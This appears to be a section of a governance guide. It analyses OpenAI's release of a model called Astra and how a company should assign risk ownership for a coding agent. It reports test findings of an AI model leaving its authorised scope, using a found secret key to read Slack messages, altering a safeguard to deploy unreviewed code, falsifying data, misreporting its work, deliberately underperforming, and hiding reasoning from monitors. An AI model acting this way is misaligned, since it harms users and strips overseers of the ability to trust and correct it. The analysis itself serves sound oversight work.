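The jailbreak comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over Sol, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. As a result, Sol refused only 10.3% of the prompts about severe biological threats, while Astra refused 98.2%. Astra's score is more convincing than the comparison, because half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. But the prompts were fixed, and a real attacker would adapt them.

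The remaining 8.5% also doesn't measure the share of attacks that would get past all of Astra's protections, which OpenAI tested separately. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found several new ones, which it then tried to block. The outside result is encouraging, but OpenAI's account of it doesn't give the number of attempts. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the success rate of attacks, as the coding agent's team can from its 119 tests.

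The test with off-limits targets was a direct response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second route to the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol tried to attack these systems in 55.4% of runs according to the system card, or 59.6% in a slightly updated version of the test on 22 September. Astra made no attempt in either version. OpenAI had not built training exercises to match this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra's restraint carries over to new situations, but the test involved only two planted services. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

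The UK's AI Security Institute found failures with a different test, which gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. No real systems were involved, and Astra often suspected this, so the institute is unsure how well the result predicts real-world behavior.

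The failure rate fell from 12% to 0.4% when the instruction was clearer. The coding agent's team should include such an instruction, since adding one takes almost no effort. The team would still need the network control to stop whatever the instruction does not prevent.

For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI replayed past conversations between its employees and its coding agents, then had each model produce the next turn using simulated tools. A monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. The 34 and 73 flags in the table are for results rated 3 or higher. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could try to deploy unreviewed code.

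A difference of 34 to 73 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but there are other reasons for caution. OpenAI judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol does, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior. Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap was similar after excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

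Even at this low rate, the imagined coding agent would produce about 630 serious flags a month if it ran on Astra and each of its million monthly sessions resembled one of these tasks. Most would fall far short of a catastrophe, but someone would have to review them.

The workplace tests show that the value of a control can depend on the model. Instructions on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A team that switched from Sol to Astra and still relied on its Sol measurements would greatly overestimate the benefit of these instructions.

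### The evidence against release

The main evidence against release was that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra has more control than Sol over this reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

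According to the system card, testers asked both models to reason in an unnatural form, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length and Sol in 16.1%. Testers also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such covert underperformance. In another test, Astra carried out sabotage when instructed to, sometimes without triggering the level of alert that calls in the security team.

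Astra also needs less written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

OpenAI also found some reassuring results. When testers ordered Astra to attack the planted targets, a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. Astra also showed no ability to hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and most of the evasion happened because testers had asked for it. The danger therefore seems greatest for misbehavior that takes little written reasoning and leaves no obvious trace, such as deliberately failing a test.

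This is a problem for the release decision because the case for releasing Astra consists largely of tests. OpenAI said its alignment tests made it confident enough to deploy the model despite the weaker monitoring. But if Astra can recognize a test and hide that it is adjusting its behavior, the alignment tests are also less informative, and OpenAI's two main defenses against a misaligned model share a weakness.

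Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised a similar concern. In its baseline runs of a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because it had only three days for its work and Astra's reasoning often mentioned being evaluated. Across Apollo's tests, such mentions appeared in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest.

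None of this shows that Astra was behaving well only for the tests, and on most published measures it behaved much better than Sol, which was already on sale. But Astra is a far more capable attacker. If serious misbehavior became half as common while the average damage per incident more than doubled, the overall risk would rise. OpenAI's comparisons measure how often the models misbehave much better than they measure how much damage that misbehavior could do.

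OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. The promise would make a good go/no-go criterion if OpenAI published the limit.

### The terms of release

OpenAI's decision was a conditional go. At first, only a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program, which gives vetted defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities, could use Astra. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cybersecurity work was to start with a small group of testers and expand through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

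These terms turned one model into products with very different abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to check whether a flaw is dangerous, but an attacker who took over a defender's account could use them too. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of all kinds of cyber tasks.

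OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers. The system reads the agent's reasoning and actions when the agent uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation that looks seriously misaligned. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step, so harm can occur before it reacts. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. For some API requests, the system can send the customer an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the work automatically. The buyer of an agent built on Astra would need to ask how it connects to the model.

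Monitoring is expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own training and test runs takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. It has called the cost of monitoring customers' use significant but has not given a figure. If the same 20% applied to the coding agent, a session that cost $10 to run would cost $12 with monitoring.

OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a check interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would also hinder some defensive security work.

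Starting with strict settings makes sense when nobody yet knows how attackers will use a model. But OpenAI plans to adjust the settings to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and customer complaints are much easier to count than attacks the settings prevented. A product owner in the same position could require any looser settings to pass the same tests as the original ones.

Based on an internal Safeguards Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and the company's leadership approved it. The public version of the report presents OpenAI's evidence and reasonably leaves out details that could help attackers, but it does not estimate the remaining risk or state how much risk OpenAI would accept.

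### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

OpenAI's leadership judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, a standard so loose that outsiders can hardly check whether it was met. The framework is more definite in requiring the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard for its safeguards.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before releasing Astra. The example safeguards and security practices in its framework are written for the High level. The closest public equivalent is the statement of 18 August, in which OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. These included better isolation for code that models write, tighter separation from the internet and continuous simulated attacks on the company's own defenses. OpenAI applied the strictest level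 to Astra and monitored all of the model's tool use. But it did not call any of this a Critical standard or state how well each measure had to work.

On one reading, OpenAI complied. The framework requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it, so an internal document would be enough. On 7 August OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused the Astra work that did not meet them. If those controls amounted to the standard, the remaining work already met it and OpenAI had no reason to halt that work. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that it confirmed Astra had done so only on 1 September, when the safeguards were in place.

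On the other reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August and resumed only when it had a complete standard. Some training and testing continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework's word is "halt". Eleven days later OpenAI was still putting its new requirements into effect. The argument that the duty began only on 1 September is also weak, because it would let a company avoid a halt by taking longer to confirm the rating. The argument also fits poorly with OpenAI's practice of treating a capability as present when it cannot be ruled out.

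The public evidence does not settle the question, because OpenAI has not said when it finished defining its requirements or whether they covered everything a Critical standard should. The second reading seems stronger for the days just after 7 August, since a list of controls that a company is still introducing is not obviously a standard. By the time of the release, the first reading is easier to defend. OpenAI could have prevented most of this dispute by publishing a dated document titled "Critical standard", even with the sensitive parts removed.

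OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it clearly did not. An expectation is weaker than a promise, so this was probably not a breach. But the company made its first Critical decision under rules it had already said needed to change.

The answer could have legal consequences under SB 53. But OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, to show compliance with that law, though it says there that the two documents together describe its practices. A court might first have to decide whether the duty to halt is part of the framework that the law enforces.

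OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient, rather than by invoking the framework's exception for rivals' models. That claim is harder to support, but it is a better one for outsiders to test.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September over concerns about whether it stayed within scope and how it reported its work. The company had already tested GPT-6 Astra on both qualities. That model tried to get around barriers in 19% of one set of tests, and on coding tasks it misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as Sol did. OpenAI had not published a minimum for either quality, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, or whether the company had raised its standard.

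The delay shows that releasing one Critical model did not make the next release automatic. This delay was probably easier than delaying GPT-6 Astra for longer would have been, since customers could keep using the existing version. It was also as much about ordinary reliability as about catastrophic risk. A coding agent that misreports its work can mislead the engineer meant to supervise it, whereas the same fault in a homework helper is a nuisance.

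A product team could avoid the uncertainty by using the version on sale as the minimum standard. For example, the coding agent's owner could require that, over 500 runs of the same test, each new version leave its authorized scope no more often than the current version does, and that the team record both results before anyone sets a launch date. The team would also need a fixed upper limit on how often this happens, because a poor first version would otherwise set a low standard for all later ones.

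## Who owns a risk and who may accept it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing GPT-6 Astra, but the company's leadership made the decision. The coding agent's team still has to decide who will accept the agent's residual risk. The team shouldn't pick whoever is available on 5 March 2027, because managing a risk and accepting it are different jobs.

### Five roles

| Role | What the person does | For the coding agent |
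|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Manages one risk, keeps its register entry accurate and asks for more protection when it is needed | Head of cyber misuse prevention |
| Control owner | Keeps one control working and holds the evidence that it works | Head of the network software team, for the network control |
| Accepting executive | Decides whether the residual risk is tolerable, and signs the decision | Chief operating officer |
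| Adviser | Looks for weaknesses in the case for release and recommends what to do | A review panel led by the chief risk officer |
| Auditor | Checks whether the controls and the procedure worked as others claimed | An outside firm that reports to the board |

One person can own both a risk and one of its controls. In a small company this may be the only option, and it works as long as someone else tests the control.

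The person who owns a catastrophic risk should not also accept it, because they would be judging their own work. The product owner is a poor choice too, because they are responsible for meeting the launch date. For an ordinary fault, such as a button that sometimes fails, a product owner can reasonably both own the risk and accept it. Sending every such fault to an executive would delay too much other work.

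An adviser who also makes the decision has nobody to challenge. An auditor needs the most separation and should not have designed, run or approved anything they check. For instance, an adviser who recommended the session monitor would, when auditing it, have a reason to find that it works.

After the executive accepts a risk, the risk owner still has to notice when it changes, because the acceptance covers only the risk as it stood that day.

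### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate accepts any residual risk and decides whether to deploy. Leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but only the board itself can overrule them.

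This makes clear who is responsible for a release and prevents a panel from blocking one by never finishing its work. But leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who wants another term has some reason not to oppose leadership too strongly. The framework also does not restrict who the delegate can be, so it could be an executive whose main job is to sell the product.

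Responsibility also depends on geography. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the EU's Code. The Irish company's board oversees large-scale risks for EU purposes. The framework does not explain what would happen if the Irish directors objected to a release that leadership in California had approved.

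Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires two people to approve each Risk Report. Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Because Risk Reports come out every three to six months and not with each new model, the officer also has a standing duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

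The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed, that is, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes a broader requirement that covered decisions "partly based" on marginal risk. In the July version, partial reliance only requires Anthropic to add more analysis to the report. The difference matters because the officer also makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, and so may have to decide whether their own decision needs the board's approval.

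The officer also oversees resources for the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic partly offsets this large amount of authority for one person by letting staff take such reports to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending any complaint about the officer to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company followed its main procedures. This review does not cover the substance of decisions, so it could confirm that the required people signed a decision but not that the decision was sound.

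The two companies differ most in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, a change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the same process as a release, so leadership decides and the board may step in afterwards. An executive can therefore remove an inconvenient release criterion more easily at OpenAI.

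Both companies also bring in outsiders to check their work. In April Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, so management cannot choose a friendly one on its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors now working inside OpenAI. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is close to an auditor's job. Goodfire is more of an adviser, because it will analyze models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A different firm should audit anything Goodfire helps to fix.

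### Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, leaves the deployment decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates. The recommendation to deploy that they receive must include, among other things, an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. Anthropic must also weigh benefits against risks in its Risk Reports. Including benefits is more honest than treating a release as purely a question of safety, but it gives an enthusiastic product team another way to get a release approved.

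Google DeepMind relies on councils. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Because these were only examples, outsiders couldn't tell which council would decide about a particular product. A council can combine several kinds of expertise, but it is harder to hold to account than a named person.

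xAI's framework of August 2025 stated an intention to appoint risk owners by area, for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control. An intention is weaker than an appointment. An owner for all of cyber would also be responsible for a chat assistant and a coding agent at once, so someone would still have to look after the details of each product.

OpenAI now divides responsibility by area in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but confirms that separate research leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. All report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

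TNW gives arguments for and against this division. Risk specialists who work beside engineers can change a system while it is being built, whereas a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on. But when the work is split by subject, no single team has a full view of the risks. For example, a model that escapes its test environment to steal computing power could fall under both cybersecurity and self-improvement. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on Jain, or whoever holds that job, to catch risks that span more than one team's subject.

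### The EU's allocation of responsibility

The EU's Code of Practice has a more complete scheme than any of these companies' frameworks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four responsibilities that a company has to assign:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages large-scale risks.
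- **Ownership.** Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, manage it. They pass parts of the job down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and keeps watch on them. This executive must not also run research or product development.
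- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or a similar body whether the company's processes are adequate.

A company can adapt this scheme to its own structure, but the Code presumes that a company following it in full has met its duty. The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk owner who has to plead for it each month can't run a reliable monitor.

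The Code assigns ownership of a risk to the people who build and sell the product. They can remove a feature or move a launch date, whereas a safety specialist with no say over the product can only raise objections. However, the builders and sellers also have the strongest reason to think the risk is small, and the separate monitoring executive is there to counter that optimism.

Under this scheme, the coding agent's risk owner needs a reporting line to the executive who runs the company's products. The head of cyber misuse prevention can manage the risk from day to day, but the product executive should be accountable for it. None of the four responsibilities specifically covers accepting residual risk, so the company still has to decide who does that. The chief operating officer is a reasonable choice only if they do not also run the products.

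### Dividing the work on the coding agent

The table is an invented example of one way to divide the main controls. Where a department "owns" a control, the owner is one named person in that department, with a deputy.

| Control | Product owner | Engineering | Security | Safety research | Policy | Legal | Accepting executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Funds | Owns | Tests | Advises | – | – | Approves exceptions |
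| Identity checks | Funds | Builds | Tests | – | Owns | Advises | Approves exceptions |
| Refusals | Reports errors | – | Tests | Owns | Writes rules | – | Approves exceptions |
| Session monitor | Funds reviewers | Builds | Owns | Tests | Writes rules | Advises | Approves exceptions |
| Account bans | – | Builds | Tests | – | Owns | Advises | – |
| Emergency suspension | Can order it | Owns | Can order it | Tests | – | Advises | Approves restart |

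Engineering owns the network limits because its staff run the software and can repair it at night. Security tests the limits because its staff know how to break into systems and did not build this one. Exceptions go to the accepting executive because a large customer may ask for unrestricted access, and the salesperson handling the account will probably support the request.

The policy team owns the identity check because the hard part is deciding who qualifies. Security tests the check by trying to open accounts under false names, and legal advises on what personal information the company may collect. The policy team also owns account bans, because a ban takes away a paying customer's access and someone has to hear the appeal. Security tests bans by trying to regain access after being banned.

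Refusals come mostly from training, so the safety research team owns them. The product owner can report that the agent wrongly refuses to repair security flaws but cannot loosen the refusals directly. If they could, every customer complaint would push them to loosen refusals.

Security owns the session monitor, and safety research tests it by planting examples of misuse. The product owner pays for the reviewers but shouldn't choose how many there are. The risk owner sets the number based on the expected volume of alarms, and if the product owner can't afford that many, the executive who accepts the risk needs to know.

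Several people can stop the agent in an emergency, but only the accepting executive can restart it. Restarting is more restricted because doing it too early could let an attack continue, while an unnecessary stop costs some money and annoys customers for an afternoon. The safety research team runs the emergency drills, including one outside working hours.

The legal team advises on whether each of these controls is lawful but owns none of them. It is the natural owner of the incident reports that California requires within 15 days, and it can meet that deadline only if the monitor's owner tells it about an incident promptly.

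The risk owner has no column because their job covers all of them. Every control owner could meet their own target while the combined risk remained too high. Somebody has to measure that combined risk, and the team does so through the 119 serious attempts in its test plan, which attack all the controls at once. Engineering, security, safety research and policy each own at least one of those controls, so the head of testing should report to none of them, and in this company reports to the chief risk officer.

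### When several products share a control

A product team often depends on controls it does not run, such as the coding agent's session monitor, which also serves the company's chat assistant and API.

Suppose the coding agent is on sale and 2% of serious attempts get past all its controls. This adds 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 catastrophes a year, within the tolerance of 0.01. The chat assistant's owner then complains about false alarms from the shared monitor, and the monitor's owner makes it less sensitive. It now misses 20% of the misuse that reaches it, up from 10%. If nothing else changes, 4% of attempts get past all the controls, and the added risk doubles to 0.016 a year, which puts the coding agent over its tolerance even though its own team changed nothing.

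The register entry already requires the monitor's owner to warn the coding agent's risk owner before a change. That warning could be sent on a Friday for a change on Monday, so each affected risk owner should also have to confirm in writing that their product would still be within its limits. If one refuses, the stricter setting stays until the accepting executive decides. The company could also give the coding agent its own setting, which would take some engineering time but end most of these disputes.

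Each product owner benefits from a shared control such as the monitor whether or not they pay for it, so each would prefer that another team paid. Charging for each monitored session would be fair, but it would tempt product owners to ask for less monitoring. A central budget seems a better way to pay for controls against catastrophic risk.

### Suppliers and customers

Responsibility is harder to divide when the people involved work for different companies. The AI Controls Matrix lists which supply-chain roles typically own or share each control. The next table applies three of those roles to a firm that builds a coding agent on a rented model and sells it to businesses. The table's assignments are illustrative and do not come from the matrix.

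| Control | Model provider | Application provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Does all of it | – | – |
| Refusals | Trains the model | Adds instructions and filters | Reports failures |
| Identity checks | Checks the application provider | Checks its own customers | Manages employees' accounts |
| Monitoring | Sees requests and answers | Sees commands and connections | Sees effects on its own systems |
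| Network limits | – | Enforces the approved list | Chooses the addresses |
| Emergency stop | Cuts off the model | Stops the agent | Cancels the agent's passwords |

Monitoring is the hardest responsibility to assign because each party sees only part of an attack. The model provider might see a harmless-looking request for a script, while the application provider might see the script connect to a hospital's network. They would have to share information quickly to recognize the attack, so a contract should name the people who will do this.

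The application provider decides which tools and permissions the agent has, which customers can use it, and when a person must approve an action. It can't retrain the model or inspect the security of the weights. It usually can't repeat the most informative capability tests, because these need a version of the model that does not refuse. It also can't stop the supplier from retiring the model. If the supplier replaces it, the provider's risk acceptance covers a version that no longer exists.

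A firm in this position should ask its supplier for notice before changes, a fixed model version during testing, relevant test results in confidence, and an emergency contact who can be reached at night. A small firm may get none of these. It can still assume the worst about what it doesn't know and give its agent fewer permissions, which is often its cheapest control.

Suppliers also place duties on their customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. The new rules took effect on 12 November. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that, for high-risk uses, a person must have the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. A qualified person must also watch autonomous actions and stop them if necessary.

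Because the rule requires authority, a nurse who sees the model's advice but isn't allowed to depart from it would not be enough. In effect, the customer has to appoint a control owner. But Anthropic may have no easy way of knowing whether that person exists or is paying attention, so it can't treat the rule as proof that the control works. Neither requirement obviously covers a coding agent doing ordinary software work, and its builder would have to decide independently where a person needs to step in.

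Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. A large partner may therefore need to satisfy Anthropic's reviewers as well as its own, while a small API customer would probably get only the standard terms.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to users, and the users themselves to secure the systems they control. This is a sensible starting point because a duty achieves little if the party who holds it can't carry it out. It is also convenient for a developer because it passes part of the burden to the other parties. But a product could still be dangerous even if every party secured its own system. For example, a malicious customer can approve a victim's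 address without any lapse in securing their own system. The application provider therefore needs to own the risk of the whole product, including the parts it has to ask others to control.

### An owner who cannot delay a launch

Suppose testing of the coding agent runs late and only 90 of the 119 serious attempts are complete by 5 March, all without a breach. At 95% confidence, up to 3.3% of attempts might get past the controls, which would add 0.013 catastrophes a year. The risk owner wants to wait for the remaining tests, but the product owner has booked a launch event and the risk owner has no power to move it.

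In that position, the risk owner takes the blame but lacks the means to do the job. A permanent veto would give the risk owner too much power. It would make them the person who accepts the risk, and someone who gets blame for accidents but no credit for sales may refuse everything.

A temporary hold would work better. The risk owner could stop the launch for up to five working days, and the accepting executive would have to give a written decision before the launch went ahead. Because the hold expires, it addresses OpenAI's concern about filibusters, but the executive still can't avoid the decision by saying nothing.

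The executive's authority should have a limit too. They could postpone the launch, or sell only to vetted customers among whom the team expects at most ten attempts a year, which would halve the figure to about 0.007. They should not be able to accept 0.013 on their own, because the company's tolerance is 0.01. The board should decide whether to exceed it. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk similarly sends an unusual justification to people further from the launch.

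### Two owners of one risk

Joint ownership often begins as a compromise. If attacks use both the chat assistant and the coding agent, the company might make the two products' risk owners jointly responsible. Each then assumes that the other is looking for accounts that use both products, so neither looks for them and nobody notices.

Joint acceptance of a risk is much safer than joint ownership, which makes the risk easier to neglect. Requiring two approvals makes a release harder. If Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer both have to approve a decision, a missing approval is obvious and the decision waits. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, but the natural reading is that Anthropic does not go ahead.

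When an attack crosses products, the company should pick one person to own the risk, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The other candidate can own a specific control, such as the software that links accounts, with a test and a deadline. If the two can't agree who should own the risk, their nearest shared manager should own it until they do, and will probably settle the matter quickly.

### An owner who leaves

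SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February. About five months later he moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and the leaders of each area took over responsibility for the risks. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company in July, according to TNW.

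OpenAI still took the cautious view of Astra in early August, so there is no sign that the changes stopped anyone from raising concerns. But TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who made that decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May, also names the head of preparedness as one of the people who may propose changes to it. A document that gives a power to a particular post needs checking whenever the company reorganizes.

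The coding agent's register names a deputy for the risk owner, which covers a holiday or a sudden resignation but not a reorganization in which both people move. The company could link the register to its staff directory so that an entry is flagged the day its owner changes jobs, and the owner's manager would take responsibility until a successor signs. The monitor's alarms have to be redirected the same day, or they will go to someone who no longer reads them.

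The new owner also needs the reasoning behind the numbers, such as the estimate of 20 serious attempts a year. An hour spent on this before the old owner leaves would help more than a long handover document.

When the executive who accepted a risk leaves, the acceptance should remain valid, because the company made the decision through that person and the evidence hasn't changed. But the successor now answers for a risk they never agreed to, so the successor should review every acceptance of a catastrophic risk within about a month and either sign it again or reopen it.

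## Commercial pressure and independent checks

The coding agent's product owner pays for several of its controls and can order an emergency shutdown, but is not allowed to accept its catastrophic risk. This rule needs a defense, since the product owner usually knows the product better than the executive who signs the acceptance.

### Why the product owner should not accept the risk

The case for the rule has four premises:

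1. Companies reward product owners for shipping.
2. Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on people outside the company.
3. Catastrophes are too rare for product owners to learn from experience.
4. People judge their own tests kindly.

If these claims are true, a product owner will tend to accept too much risk, even when acting in good faith, and nothing in their ordinary work will correct this. They can still help run the controls, because someone else can retest a control to find out whether it works, but a decision to accept a risk can't be checked that way.

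Shipping a product is easy to reward because it has a date and a visible result, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that a delay prevented. Commercial pressure also affects testing. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time for its models from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, the company referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

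An invented example shows the problem of harm to outsiders. Suppose that delaying the coding agent by a month would cost its developer $5 million in sales, and that launching now adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so society would be better off if the developer waited. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $2 million, and it can expect to be $3 million better off by launching now. The risk of also losing its reputation and customers would make the developer more cautious, but it can't lose more than it is worth.

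It is hard to learn from experience here because even a reckless product owner will probably have a clean record. If the agent added catastrophes at its tolerated rate of 0.01 a year, there would be a 97% chance of none in three years. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 74%. Near misses are more common, and a team can learn a lot from them, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but only if it looks for them.

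A team can be strongly tempted to judge a test leniently even when its product is good enough. The agent's launch depends on 119 serious attempts without a breach. If the true failure rate were 2%, within the permitted 2.5%, there would still be a 91% chance of at least one breach, after which the team would have to fix the weakness and start again. If a tester got through on attempt 112, the team could easily find reasons not to count it, such as that the tester used to work for the company or that the trick would be useless in practice. Such reasons are sometimes correct, but people whose launch depends on the answer are badly placed to decide.

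The same argument applies, less strongly, to the executive who does accept the risk. The company rewards its chief operating officer for growth, and outsiders would bear most of the harm from that officer's mistakes too. Moving the decision upward reduces the conflict of interest, because an executive with several products loses less when one launch is delayed. It doesn't remove the conflict, so the company also needs checks by people who have nothing to gain from the launch.

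### Objections to separate reviewers

Reviewers who are further from a product know less about it. An executive who reads a short summary may not realize that the agent's customers often approve hundreds of network addresses at once, whereas the product owner hears about it every week. The product owner should therefore write the case for release, and the executive should question them about it in person. But the product owner should not make the decision, because knowing a product well does not make anyone neutral about its launch date.

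Separate review can also slow a team down. The consulting firm Bain says companies typically involve risk staff too late to shape a project, so those staff either ask more questions or choose the cautious option. It recommends assigning a risk specialist to a team while the team is still developing the idea. Bain reports, without giving figures, that one bank had fewer handoffs and faster delivery after adding specialists to its product teams. The bank was presumably dealing with ordinary business risks, but it is plausible that early involvement saves time, since a design is easier to change than a finished product.

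A team may also stop caring about a risk once someone else has to sign for it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of this, quoting a product manager who trusted that colleagues had already checked whether the company was using an AI tool responsibly. The best remedy is to keep the product owner accountable for something specific. The coding agent's owner could sign a statement that the controls and test records are as described, while the executive signs for the remaining risk. The product owner's annual review could count overdue work on controls as well as launches.

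### How product managers see their role

The study by Smith and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, is the closest thing to direct evidence on these incentives. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, about half of them product managers.

The interviews support the premise that companies reward shipping. One manager described promotions and rewards as "very tied to shipping stuff", and many interviewees described a trade-off between achieving measurable short-term results and preventing possible later harm. The survey supports the premise less strongly. Only 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% were unclear about what responsibility meant.

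About 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice, most often one that required few resources. For example, 47% had acted to protect data privacy, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships, largely because engineers and ethics specialists saw them that way. The managers themselves more often said they upheld standards their superiors had set. Smith and colleagues ask who ends up responsible if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their superiors do. If a company names one executive to accept the risk, it is at least clear who is responsible.

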